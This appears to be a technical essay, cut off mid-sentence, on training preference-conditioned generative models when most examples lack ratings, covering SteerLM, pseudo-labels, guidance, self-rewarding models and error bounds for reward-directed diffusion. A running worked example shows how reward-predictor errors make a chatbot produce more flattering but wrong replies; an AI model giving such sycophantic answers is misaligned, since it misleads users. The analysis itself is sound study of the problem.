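# Training a preference-conditioned model when some examples have no preference label: using a frozen reward predictor in place of the missing label

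## Training on a preference label that is sometimes missing

A preference-conditioned model is a generative model that takes a prompt and a label for how good the answer should be, and learns to produce an answer that fits both. For example, it should write a good reply when the label is 9 and a poor one when the label is 2. To learn this, the model needs rated examples, but people have rated only a small share of the text and images available for training. A common remedy is to train a second model, a reward predictor, on the rated examples and use its estimates in place of the missing ratings.

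SteerLM, a chat model built at NVIDIA, is a typical case. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) had 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced dataset in which people scored each reply for quality, humour, toxicity and other attributes. They also had 348,600 conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has no such scores, so they had about seven unrated conversations for every rated one.

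Write x for the prompt, y for the response and c for the preference label. The model is then p(y|x,c), and c is its condition. In a chat model the condition is just more text, placed between the prompt and the response. Here is one training example, invented but close to SteerLM's format (the real strings also contain markers that separate the three parts):

`How often should I water a cactus? quality:8,toxicity:0,humor:1,helpfulness:8 Every two or three weeks in summer, and hardly at all in winter.`

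The order matters because a language model works from left to right and predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from everything before it. A label in front of the response can shape the response. The training loss counts only the response tokens:

L(x, y, c) = −log p(y | x, c) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, c, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the reply about the cactus were rude and wrong, the string would contain quality:1, and the model would still learn from it what a reply of quality 1 looks like.

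Ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises −log p(y|x), with no preference label, so the model learns to imitate bad replies as readily as good ones unless someone removes the bad ones first. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward to distinguish good replies from bad. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the model generates responses, a learned reward r(x,y) scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm maximises r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)), where π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started from, and β sets how strongly the penalty keeps π near ρ. RLHF therefore treats the score as a target and has to generate new text throughout training, whereas preference-conditioned training treats the score as an input, uses existing text, and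 lets whoever uses the model choose the score. Because preference-conditioned training uses only responses already in the dataset, the model learns to imitate the best of them but does not search for better ones.

### Learning the reward predictor

The reward predictor, q(c|x,y), takes a prompt and a response and estimates the label. With absolute ratings, training it is ordinary supervised learning. Dong and colleagues converted each rating to an integer from 0 to 9 and fine-tuned a language model on the same kind of string, but with the attributes after the response, so that the model learns to predict them. The loss is −log q(c|x,y), and the model outputs a probability for every possible label. For a continuous score, the predictor can be trained by regression. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) does this by fitting a function to a small set of noisy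 rewards. This kind of regression gives one number per example, with no estimate of its uncertainty.

People use absolute rating scales differently, and some raters are much stricter than others. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for a number, so they asked people to pick the best of four texts instead. Comparisons are noisy too. On two of their tasks, the researchers themselves agreed with one another on only about 60% of these choices, where guessing would give 25%.

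The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers one item to another is its share of their combined strength. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, and the formula becomes

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)),

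where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training minimises −log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)) over pairs in which a person preferred y⁺ to y⁻. With four options instead of two, the denominator has four terms.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. Scores of 2 and 1 imply that people prefer the first response 73% of the time, and so do scores of 102 and 101. A raw score of 2 means nothing on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the related point that a single Bradley–Terry score is not a probability until a separate calibration step converts it into one. If people only compare responses to the same prompt, adding 5 to the score of every response about cacti and leaving all other scores unchanged would also not affect how well the model fits the comparisons.

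An arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores is mostly harmless in RLHF, because adding a constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt does not change which of them RLHF favours. The offset matters when the score is used as a condition, since "quality 8" has to mean roughly the same thing on every prompt. Ziegler and colleagues shifted and scaled their reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's outputs, and one could divide such a score into levels and use the levels as labels. That sets the overall scale but does not remove offsets between prompts. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), on training software-engineering agents, treats fitted scores as relative to one task and standardises them within groups of attempts at that task. This removes the offset, but the top label then marks the best attempt in its group, even if the whole group is poor. These limitations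 are a fair argument for collecting absolute ratings when the score will be used as a condition.

### Four ways to treat an unlabelled example

The simplest option is to discard examples that have no preference label. This takes no computation and adds no errors, and it may well be the right choice when ratings are plentiful. When ratings are scarce, it wastes most of the data. *Diffusion Models and Semi-Supervised Learners Benefit Mutually with Few Labels* (You, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses as few as one labelled image per class and states that a set that small is not enough to train a conditional image model.

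One can also keep the example and give it a blank condition, a special symbol ∅ in place of c. The device comes from diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it step by step. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, took fully labelled images and replaced the label with ∅ at random during training, so that one network learned to predict the noise both with a label and without. When generating, they combined the two predictions:

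ε̃ = (1 + w) ε(z, c) − w ε(z, ∅)

Here z is the noisy image, ε is the network's estimate of the noise, and w is the guidance strength. At w = 0 this is the ordinary conditional model. A larger w exaggerates the label's effect. *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) describes the same rule with a scale γ, equal to 1 + w. The label has no effect at γ = 0 and its normal effect at γ = 1. Above 1, the samples can follow the label more closely but with less variety.

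Ho and Salimans had the labels and hid them. Su, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Conditional Diffusion via Label Augmentation*, give the blank to images that really have no label. If the labels are missing at random, the blank condition learns the overall distribution of responses, good and bad mixed in their natural proportions:

p(y | x, ∅) = Σ_c p(c | x) p(y | x, c) = p(y | x)

The gain comes through shared parameters. The network learns about images in general from the unlabelled examples, so it can use its few labels to learn what the labels change. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares feature statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the class-averaged FID was 28.75 with 1,000 labelled images. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images lowered it to 14.94, about the same as with 5,000 labelled images alone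 (15.32).

So a blank is a good deal better than the bin, at least for pictures. But it never tells the model whether a given unrated response was good, and the theory of Su and colleagues shows the cost. With N labelled and M unlabelled examples, their bound on the error (in total variation distance, ignoring logarithms) is of order

N^(−1/2) + M^(−s/(2s+d)),

where d is the dimension of the data and s measures how smooth its distribution is. Training on the labelled examples alone gives the same expression with N in both places. More unlabelled data shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. The result also assumes that missing labels are independent of the data and that whatever helps model the overall distribution helps with the labelled parts too. Preference data can easily break the first assumption. SteerLM's unrated conversations come from a different dataset than its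 rated ones, so a blank condition there would partly come to mean "from HH-RLHF". And a bird differs from a truck far more visibly than a quality-7 reply differs from a quality-5 one.

A predicted label supplies the information that a blank leaves out. Training usually uses the label that the predictor rates most likely, ĉ = argmax q(c|x,y), as though a person had assigned it. SteerLM does this, as do You et al., who used a classifier to label all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, including the few that already had true labels. Their image generator reached an FID (lower is better) of 3.08 with one true label for each of the 1,000 classes and 2.52 with two, against 2.29 for a comparable generator trained on every true label.

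Filling in the missing labels takes little compute, one run of the predictor per example, but the model then trains on the predictor's mistakes as if they were correct labels. A response that the predictor rates 51% good and 49% bad gets the same label as one it rates 99% good. The FID figures are little help in detecting these mistakes, because a plain FID measures whether the images as a whole look real and would barely change if the generator drew penguins for "ostrich" and ostriches for "penguin". Self-training, where a model learns from its own confident guesses, has a worse problem, because poor predictions can reinforce themselves (Kingma, Rezende and colleagues, 2014, *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models*). A frozen predictor avoids this because it no longer learns, though the errors it already has stay in the data.

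The remaining treatment keeps the uncertainty. Instead of committing to one label, it averages the loss over all of them, weighted by the predictor's probabilities:

L(x, y) = Σ_c q(c | x, y) · [−log p(y | x, c)]

If the predictor gives a reply a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, the loss is 0.7 times the loss under "good" plus 0.3 times the loss under "bad". Kingma and colleagues use a similar weighted sum for unlabelled examples, with an extra entropy term that matters while q is still being trained. The sum multiplies the computation by the number of labels, so two labels double it and ten quality levels multiply it by ten. SteerLM's seven attributes with ten levels each would give ten million combinations, too many for the full sum. Drawing one label at random from q each time the example comes up gives the same loss on average and computes the loss for only one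 label, but the gradient is noisier.

Averaging also requires calibrated probabilities. If the predictor's probabilities are too spread out, every response counts partly as good and partly as bad, and the model learns that the label hardly matters. If the predictor is overconfident, averaging gives nearly the same result as using the single most likely label. A Bradley–Terry score does not provide a distribution over quality levels. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a broader family of probabilistic reward models. A predictor that outputs probabilities over ordered quality levels would be better suited to averaging.

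### The procedure from ratings to requests

Yuan and colleagues describe a general version of the predicted-label method, which fits a reward function on the small labelled set, uses that function to label the large unlabelled set, trains a conditional model on the result, and generates samples conditioned on a chosen reward. The steps below add the details needed for text and comparisons.

1. Fit the reward predictor q on the labelled examples, and hold some ratings back to check it.
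2. If the ratings are comparisons, put the scores on a common scale and cut them into levels. Absolute ratings need at most some rounding.
3. Freeze the predictor, so that the labels stay put while the other model learns. Its ratings may later drift from what people want, which is one reason to keep collecting a few fresh ones.
4. Run it over the unlabelled examples and store the most likely label for each, or the whole distribution if the plan is to average.
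5. Put each label in front of its response and train p(y|x,c) on the lot. For labelled examples one can keep the human rating or overwrite it with the predictor's; SteerLM and You and colleagues both overwrite.
6. For guidance at generation time, replace the label with a blank in a random share of the examples during training.
7. At use, choose the requested score, put it where the label was in training, and generate.

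In the last step, one option is to request the maximum, as Dong and colleagues did in their evaluation by setting quality and helpfulness to 9 and every other attribute to 0. A model trained on many examples labeled 9 can imitate them. Requesting a value higher than any in the data is riskier, because raising the target moves samples away from the training data as well as toward higher reward, and Yuan and colleagues warn that moving away from the data may hurt sample quality.

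## Why the reward predictor can be held fixed

The procedure above freezes the reward predictor before the preference-conditioned model starts training, so nothing corrects the predictor's mistakes from then on. How much harm those mistakes do depends on what the model learns from predicted labels, which a short calculation can settle. Write p_θ for the preference-conditioned model with parameters θ, to keep it apart from the distribution of the data. If training averages over the possible labels of each unlabelled example, the full loss is

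L(θ) = −Σ_labelled log p_θ(y|x,c) − λ Σ_unlabelled Σ_c q(c|x,y) log p_θ(y|x,c).

Training updates θ and keeps q fixed. The weight λ sets how much an unlabelled example counts relative to a labelled one. When λ = 0, training is ordinary training on the labelled examples, and when λ = 1, every example counts equally.

### What the model learns from predicted labels

Take one prompt x, and suppose the unlabelled responses to it follow a distribution p(y|x). The average unlabelled loss for this prompt is

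−Σ_y p(y|x) Σ_c q(c|x,y) log p_θ(y|x,c).

Now group the terms by label. Let q(c|x) = Σ_y p(y|x) q(c|x,y), which is the overall share of label c among the predictions for this prompt. The same loss becomes

Σ_c q(c|x) · [−Σ_y p̃(y|x,c) log p_θ(y|x,c)], where p̃(y|x,c) = p(y|x) q(c|x,y) / q(c|x).

The bracketed term is a cross-entropy, which is smallest when p_θ equals p̃. So with enough data and a flexible enough model, p_θ(y|x,c) approaches p(y|x) q(c|x,y) / q(c|x). This is Bayes' rule with the predictor's label probabilities in place of people's. It takes the distribution of existing responses, p(y|x), and reweights each response by the predicted probability that it has label c.

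The target distribution is p(y|x) h(c|x,y) / h(c|x), where h(c|x,y) is the probability that a person would give response y the label c. The model learns this distribution if the predictor q equals h on the unlabelled responses. If q differs from h on those responses, then apart from contrived cases the model learns the wrong distribution for at least one label. It can still learn the right distribution for the other label. For example, if the predictor halves every response's probability of being good, the factor cancels in the formula, so the model learns the correct distribution for "good" but not for "bad". A predictor that underrates all responses by the same factor is therefore much less of a problem than one that overrates a particular kind of response.

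Yuan and colleagues also define their diffusion model's target as the distribution given the predicted reward, and they separately bound the error this introduces.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a business plan that contains an arithmetic mistake. Half of the existing replies are helpful (H) and find the mistake. The other half are flattering but wrong (F), and they praise the plan and miss the mistake. People call 80% of H and 20% of F good. H therefore makes up 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 80% of the replies that people call good, so a model asked for a good reply should produce H 80% of the time.

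Now suppose the predictor is right about H but assigns F a 50% chance of being good. A model trained only on the predictor's labels produces H 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 61.5% of the time, so the share of flattering wrong replies rises from 20% to 38.5%.

Human labels on a tenth of the examples hardly help. With λ = 1, the average chance that F carries the label "good" is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47, and H's share rises to 0.8/1.27 = 63%. Lowering λ to 1/9 gives the human and predicted labels equal total weight, which raises H's share to 69.6%. But the model then depends more on the small human-labeled sample, which the predicted labels were meant to avoid.

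More unlabelled data does not help either, because it brings p_θ closer to p̃, which already contains the predictor's error about F. Raising the number of unlabelled examples per labelled one from nine to 99 lowers the share of H from 63% to 61.7%.

### Hard labels change the distribution too

All of this assumes that training averages over the possible labels (soft labels). SteerLM and many other systems use only the most likely label (hard labels), which changes what the model learns even if the predictor is perfect. Suppose a correct predictor gives H an 80% chance of being good and F a 20% chance. A cut-off at 0.5 labels every H "good" and every F "bad", so a model asked for a good reply produces only H.

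A user may well prefer that, but the distribution differs from the one that human ratings define, because "good" now means "most people would call this good". Anyone who originally defined the label as a majority verdict would want hard labels, but these are brittle near the cut-off, as the next table shows. The predictor predicts H correctly in every row.

| Predicted chance that F is good | Share of H in "good" replies, soft labels | Share of H in "good" replies, hard labels |
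|---|---|---|
| 20% (correct) | 80% | 100% |
| 49% | 62% | 100% |
| 51% | 61% | 50% |

At 51%, every reply in the dataset carries the label "good", and the model has no example of a bad one.

The best experimental comparison favours hard labels, though. In *High-Fidelity Image Generation With Fewer Labels*, Lucic, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on ImageNet, using true classes for a fraction of the images and a classifier's labels for the rest. In a GAN, a generator learns to make images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. With 20% of the true labels, hard predicted labels matched the 8.4 FID of a GAN trained on all of them, whereas soft labels did worse, at 10.4. The researchers had expected soft labels to help when true labels were scarce. They suspected that the way their discriminator uses labels was the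 cause, but had no evidence for that.

I would be slow to carry this result over to preferences.

An ImageNet picture nearly always has one correct class, so a soft label mostly reflects the classifier's uncertainty, and replacing it with the most likely class often gives the correct label. But when people disagree about a reply, the correct label is split, and a hard label discards the information about their disagreement.

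### Reasons to stop training the predictor

People rate a reply after reading it, so the reply is a cause and the rating is its effect. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism turning a cause into an effect carries no information about how often each cause occurs, so a change in those frequencies gives no reason to expect the mechanism to change. A generator that produces more flattery therefore changes p(y|x) but leaves h(c|x,y) alone, and people should go on calling 20% of F good. The main argument for a fixed predictor is that it estimates h(c|x,y), which the generator's training does not alter. This holds only approximately for human raters, because someone who has just read fifty flattering replies may start marking them down.

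A fixed dataset also means the predictor's inputs don't change. In RLHF, the reward model has to score whatever the language model currently writes, and Ziegler and colleagues warn of a large distribution shift once the language model has moved far from its starting point. In one version of their training, they kept collecting human comparisons and retrained the reward model 19 times. In 71% of comparisons on the TL;DR summarisation dataset, people preferred the resulting model to one trained with a reward model that was trained only once. On the simpler task of continuing text with positive sentiment, the two versions tied. Preference-conditioned training on existing text avoids this shift because the predictor never scores the generator's output. The predictor can rate every unlabelled response once, before training starts, and then be removed from memory.

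The loss gives another reason to hold q fixed. If q were also trained to lower L, then for a given generator, the unlabelled term would be smallest when q put all its probability on the label that makes the response most likely under p_θ, whether or not people would give the response that label.

In the example, q can lower the loss by giving wrong labels. With the correct soft predictor, each label leaves an 80:20 split between H and F, so the loss is 0.72 bits per reply if we count only whether a reply is H or F. If q instead called every F good and every H bad, the label would determine the kind of reply, and the loss on unlabelled examples would drop to zero. Even with correct human labels on a tenth of the examples, the overall loss would be 0.40 bits, still well below 0.72. Calling every H good and every F bad would lower it further, to 0.14, and a predictor that starts out roughly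 right would probably move that way rather than swap the labels. But real replies also differ in length, topic and language, and a label that marked the language would reduce the loss far more than one that marked quality.

Kingma and colleagues do train q and the generator together, but their objective includes two terms besides the weighted sum, the entropy of q and the log-probability of the label, which remove this incentive. With those terms, the correct labels and the swapped ones both give a loss of exactly one bit per unlabelled reply in the example. The objective then neither favours nor penalises the swap, so the human labels have to determine what each label means. Their original objective trained q only on unlabelled data, so they added an ordinary classification loss on the labelled examples. Once q is frozen, the entropy and label terms no longer affect the generator, and the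 classification loss has already been used to train q. The remaining loss is the one at the start of this section, apart from an additional hidden variable in their model.

Lucic and colleagues compared a classifier trained beforehand and then fixed with one that learned during GAN training. With 20% of the true labels, the fixed classifier matched the fully labelled GAN's FID of 8.4, while the other gave 13.9, and the gap widened with fewer labels. But the classifiers also differed in other ways. The fixed one was a large separate network that had also learned from unlabelled images, by predicting how far each had been rotated. The other was a single layer on top of the discriminator and used soft labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for training a good classifier first than for never updating it.

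### When a fixed predictor is good enough

The argument for freezing the predictor needs two conditions. One is that, for a given prompt and response, whether a person rated the response must not depend on the rating it received or would have received. Otherwise the rated examples misrepresent h, and the predictor learns that error.

Feedback buttons can easily cause this. Suppose users who like a reply always rate it, and users who dislike it rate it one time in four. The 20% of users who approve of F all rate it, and so do a quarter of the 80% who disapprove, which is another 20% of users. Half of F's ratings are then favourable. For H, which 80% of users approve of, the favourable share is 0.8/0.85 = 94%. A predictor that fits these ratings perfectly will produce a "good" model that gives H 65% of the time instead of 80%, however many ratings are collected this way.

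People may, however, choose what to rate by looking at the prompt and response. If they rate only short responses, the ratings are still an unbiased sample of what people think of those responses. A blank condition has a stricter requirement, that missing labels be independent of the data. SteerLM's rated and unrated conversations come from different datasets, which is acceptable as long as the raters would have applied the same standards to both. If the rated and unrated responses have different distributions, the model learns from a mixture of the two, so "good" means good among the pooled responses.

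The other condition is that q must be accurate on the unlabelled responses, and having the same h everywhere does not guarantee this. Schölkopf and colleagues caution that fitting a predictor to finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common and poorly elsewhere. If longer responses were usually rated higher, the predictor may give the highest score to a rambling response five times the length of any it was trained on.

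People can check the predictor by rating a random sample of the unlabelled set and comparing their ratings with its predictions. The comparison has to be made separately for different kinds of reply, including any that the predictor seems likely to score wrongly, because matching the overall average is not enough. In the example, a predictor that gave every reply a 50% chance of being good would match the human average exactly without distinguishing H from F.

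### Whether unlabelled replies could improve the predictor

Training q on the unlabelled responses before freezing it may not improve it. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that extra observations of a cause (here, the response) don't help to predict its effect (the rating), because they assume that the distribution of causes contains no information about the mechanism. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a Bayesian model, where extra observations of the cause don't help to learn the mechanism and may slow learning. Extra observations of the cause can help if there are also observations of some further consequence of the effect. For ratings, that might be the user's next message, since a reader who liked a reply is more likely to say thanks.

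In image recognition, by contrast, the class can cause the image. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, a person intends to write a 7, and that intention produces the image. Predicting the class then means reasoning from effect to cause, and unlabelled images can help because images of the same class tend to cluster. Results from image generation, where a labeller can learn a lot from unlabelled pictures, may therefore not carry over to a reward predictor, which has less to gain from unlabelled replies.

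Unlabelled replies probably teach a reward predictor something about ratings, though less than labelled ones do. Schölkopf and colleagues prove no theorems, and their independence assumption fits human writing imperfectly because writers imitate what readers like. How common a kind of reply is may therefore carry some information about how people would rate it. Pretraining on unlabelled text also clearly helps a predictor process text, which is why Ziegler and colleagues started their reward model from a language model. But if only 20% of people would call flattering replies good, training on more unlabelled examples of them does not reveal that figure, which has to come from asking people.

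### From pseudo-labels to self-rewarding models

Training a model on its own guesses is older than deep learning. In *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*, Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues (2026) mention self-training methods from 1995 and 2000, and trace the deep-learning version to Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013). Lee trained one network to classify handwritten digits, partly on its own hard labels for unlabelled images. He recomputed these labels at every weight update, so the labeller was never frozen. A coefficient α played the same role as λ. Lee raised it slowly from zero to 3 because early guesses are poor, and giving them too much weight disturbs training even on the labelled images. With 100 labelled digits, the pseudo-labels cut the error rate from 21.9% to 16.2%.

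According to Lee, hard pseudo-labels push the network towards confident predictions, which moves the boundary between classes into regions with few images. This works well for digits because few of them lie halfway between, say, a 3 and an 8. It may work less well for replies, because a helpful reply and a flattering wrong one can share nearly all their words, and there may be no sparse region between them. Kage and colleagues report that most later methods also use hard labels to encourage confident predictions. This reason does not apply to a frozen predictor, because it cannot become more confident.

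Kage et al. also count knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from labels supplied by a teacher network, as a form of pseudo-labelling. A frozen reward predictor is a one-way teacher of this kind, although its student learns to generate responses rather than to rate them. You et al. likewise treat their classifier and image generator as separate black boxes, and finish training the classifier before they start training the generator. Some semi-supervised preference methods, covered in a later section, keep training the predictor.

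In a self-rewarding language model, the same network generates and rates responses, so the generator and the rater change together. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model, r_t(x,y) = log π_t(y|x). In each round, the model generates pairs of responses, and training raises the average reward while a penalty limits how far the model changes. The new model then defines the reward for the next round.

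Their theory turns on how concentrated the model is at the start. Let κ₀ be the average over prompts of 1/π₀(y\*|x), where y\* is the model's most likely response. If that response has probability 1% on every prompt, κ₀ is 100. Fu and colleagues count a single round as a failure on a prompt if the new model gives its own most likely response a probability of at most one half. In the worst case, with n samples and a set Π of candidate models, the failure rate is at least of order

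(κ₀ log|Π| / n)^(1/2).

Further rounds help. After T rounds, the share of prompts on which the most likely response has probability 1 − δ or less is at most of order

(1 / (γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)],

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the most likely response has in any round, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between it and the runner-up. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so a diffuse starting model soon stops mattering.

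The theorem guarantees that the model concentrates its probability on one answer, but not that people prefer that answer. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an external preference. Suppose a model produces F 51% of the time and H 49%. If the reward and the penalty have equal weight and there is no sampling error, each round squares the two probabilities and rescales them to sum to one. After seven rounds, the model produces F 99.4% of the time.

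Fu and colleagues do cite experiments in which log-probability rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks, plausibly because a capable model's most likely answer to a reasoning problem is often correct. They prove their results for finite sets of models and a linear model class, and leave full transformers as an open problem. They contrast self-rewarding, a coupled system in which the data and the reward both shift, with classical pseudo-labelling, which has a fixed pool of inputs. With a frozen predictor and a fixed dataset, the share of flattering replies in the worked example settles at 38.5%, however long training continues.

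## An image model trained on predicted rewards, and the theory of its errors

The worked example took the predictor's error as given and assumed that the preference-conditioned model learned its target exactly. In practice, the predictor's error depends on how many ratings it learned from, and the conditional model adds its own errors. Yuan and colleagues bound both errors for a diffusion model trained on predicted rewards. Their bound also accounts for the added error from requesting a score that few or no training examples have.

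Their setting has no prompt x. The output y is an image, written as a list of D numbers, c is its reward, and a is the requested score.

To teach a diffusion model to remove noise, each training step takes a clean image y, picks a random time t and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

y_t = e^(−t/2) y + √(1 − e^(−t)) ε

At t = 0 the image is clean, and at large t almost nothing of it remains. A network receives the noisy image y_t, t and c and learns to estimate the noise. Yuan and colleagues instead have it estimate the gradient of log p_t(y_t|c), the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. This gradient equals the expected noise multiplied by −1/√(1 − e^(−t)). Generation runs backwards from pure noise and stops at a small time t₀. The network receives c at every step, so changing the requested score changes the whole path from noise to image.

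### The algorithm and its assumptions

The algorithm is the predicted-label procedure described earlier, with N labelled images and a much larger number M of unlabelled ones. In the main version of the theory, the predictor is linear, f̂(y) = θ̂·y, and ridge regression finds its weights by minimising

Σᵢ (θ·yᵢ − cᵢ)² + |θ|²

over the labelled images. The |θ|² keeps the weights small. The predictor then gives each unlabelled image the label ĉ = f̂(y) + ξ, where ξ is a little Gaussian noise. Yuan and colleagues add this noise only for the sake of the proof. Without it, the images with a predicted reward of exactly a would form an infinitely thin slice of the data, with no ordinary probability density. The diffusion model trains on the M newly labelled images alone, so the original ratings reach it only through the predictor.

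The theory assumes that the labelled and unlabelled images come from the same distribution, and that each measured reward is the true reward f\*(y) plus Gaussian noise. It also assumes that the images lie in a flat subspace with d dimensions, usually far fewer than D. Each image is y = Au, where u is a list of d Gaussian numbers and the matrix A turns them into an image. The flatness is a simplification, but the low dimension has some support. Yuan and colleagues cite an estimate that ImageNet pictures, at 150,528 numbers each, have an intrinsic dimension of no more than 43.

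Finally, the true reward is linear inside the subspace and suffers outside it:

f\*(y) = θ\*·y∥ − h(y⊥)

Here y∥ is the part of y inside the subspace and y⊥ the part outside. The weights θ\* have length 1, and the penalty h is zero inside the subspace and never falls as y moves further out. In protein design, a molecule too unlike natural proteins easily becomes unstable and loses its value. The paper has a plus sign before h in its main text and its description of the simulation, but a minus in its appendix. Only the minus fits the discussion. Every labelled image lies inside the subspace, so the predictor cannot learn h from the ratings.

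### Three sources of error

Theorem 4.6 bounds the shortfall, which is the requested score minus the average true reward of the generated images. Let P_a be the distribution of real images with predicted reward a, which is what the diffusion model tries to learn. The predictor's average over P_a is a by definition. The generated images can then fall short because the predictor is wrong about P_a, because they differ from P_a within the subspace, or because they leave the subspace. With high probability,

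a − E[f\*(y)] ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃.

E₁ is the predictor's error on the images it rates at a:

E₁ = √(Tr(Σ̂⁻¹Σ_a)) · O(√(d log N / N))

Σ̂ measures how widely the labelled images spread in each direction, and Σ_a does the same for the images in P_a. The trace sums the ratio of the second spread to the first over the d directions, so it is large when the requested images vary in a direction in which the labelled ones hardly do. In the simplest case, where u is standard normal, the trace is about a² + d − 1. With d = 16, this is 16 for a request of 1, 31 for a request of 4 and 271 for a request of 16. The bound on E₁ is therefore about four times as high for a request of 16 as for a request of 1. M does not appear in the bound.

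Yuan and colleagues compare this term with regret in an off-policy bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner picks actions, sees a noisy reward for each, and tries to find actions with high rewards. In the off-policy version, it has only a record of actions chosen by someone else and cannot try new ones. Regret is the gap between the target reward and the actual reward of the learner's choice. Here the images are the actions and the labelled set is the record. E₁ has the same form as the standard regret bound for linear rewards, with d in place of D, as though the subspace were given in advance.

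The comparison explains why adding more predicted labels doesn't change E₁: they add nothing to the record. Some off-policy methods lower their value estimates for actions that the record covers poorly. This algorithm has no such correction, so the only protection is to request a modest reward.

E₂ is the diffusion model's error within the subspace, and it would remain even if the predictor were perfect:

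E₂ = O(S(a) · a · ((d²D + D²d)/M)^(1/6))

The factor S(a) measures how much worse the model denoises images with predicted reward a than the training images overall. For a special case in which the covariance of u is known, Yuan and colleagues bound S(a) by the larger of a and d, and conclude that E₂ grows in proportion to a up to d and in proportion to a² beyond that. Their proof first reaches a tighter bound, the larger of a and √d, and then loosens √d to d. Under the tighter bound, with 16 dimensions, the quadratic growth starts at a requested reward of 4 rather than 16. This is consistent with the geometry, since a typical standard normal u has length about √d, while an image with reward a needs a u of length at least a.

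E₃ is the average penalty h(y⊥) over the generated images. Its size depends on h, which is unknown, but the theory does bound how far the images stray:

E|y⊥| = O(√(t₀D) + √δ · √(a²/b + d))

The part with t₀ is noise left over from stopping early. The rest arises because the network has to learn the subspace from the data, and δ measures how far the learned subspace tilts away from the true one. The constant b depends on how much the true reward varies within the subspace. A small tilt matters more for an image far from the centre than for an ordinary one, so the distance grows with a. Stopping later would leave less noise but increase the denoising error behind E₂. Yuan and colleagues choose t₀ to suit E₂.

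Apart from logarithms, the bounds respond to more data and higher requests as follows.

| Change | E₁, reward estimation | E₂, within the subspace | Distance outside the subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many labelled images | halves | unchanged | unchanged |
| 64 times as many unlabelled images | unchanged | halves | falls by 29% to 65% |
| Twice the requested score, once it is large | doubles | quadruples | at most doubles |

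These are upper bounds with unknown constants, and the sixth root in E₂ probably comes more from the proof than from how diffusion models behave. Yuan and colleagues write that they did not try to optimise the analysis behind it. They also extend the theory to curved reward functions and neural networks, where the error falls much more slowly. The labelled data contribute an error of order N^(−α/(2α+d)), where α is the smoothness of the reward, and the unlabelled data contribute one of order M^(−2/(3(d+6))). With d = 16 and α = 2, halving the labelled-data error takes about a thousand times as many ratings, and halving the unlabelled-data error takes 8.6 billion times as many images. These figures are not suitable for planning a dataset, but the theory is useful for showing which kind of data can reduce which error.

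*Multi-Objective Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives a related theory for the case where outputs are scarce instead of labels. A generator has to serve several tasks, and there are many conditions but few with matching outputs. Small specialist models learn from these few pairs and generate more outputs, and a larger general model learns from the generated outputs. The number of pairs required then depends only on how complex the specialists are. Similarly, in Yuan and colleagues' linear theory, the ratings only have to determine a reward function with d weights, while the unlabelled images teach the model what images look like.

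### Requests beyond the data

The theorem guarantees an average reward of at least the requested reward, a, minus the errors, and the errors grow faster than a. Suppose, for illustration, that the errors total 0.1a². The guaranteed average reward is then 2.5 for a request of 5, but 0 for a request of 10.

Yuan and colleagues tested this on synthetic data that satisfy most of their assumptions, with d = 16 and D = 64. They trained the predictor on 8,192 labelled examples and the diffusion model on 65,536 unlabelled ones, then evaluated the diffusion model on 2,048 generated samples, averaging over five runs. The true reward within the subspace has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about 88 of the 65,536 training examples should have a reward above 3 and about two should have a reward above 4. The chance that any exceeds 5 is 2%.

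The average true reward rose almost in proportion to the requested score when requests were small, but fell once they passed a certain point. The rewards also became more spread out and fell below the requested value, while the samples moved further outside the subspace and the distribution shift increased rapidly. No person's taste had changed, and the predictor had learned from thousands of correctly specified examples, so this decline can happen even when the predictor is well trained.

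Their image experiment is less direct than it first looks. They took Stable Diffusion v1.5, an existing text-to-image model, and did not retrain it. The "true" reward came from an image classifier whose last layer they had replaced with random weights. This happened to favour colourful natural scenes over dull monochrome ones, but no person rated anything. They scored the CIFAR-10 training images with it, added noise to the scores, and trained a small network μ to predict them. At each denoising step, they then nudged the image in the direction

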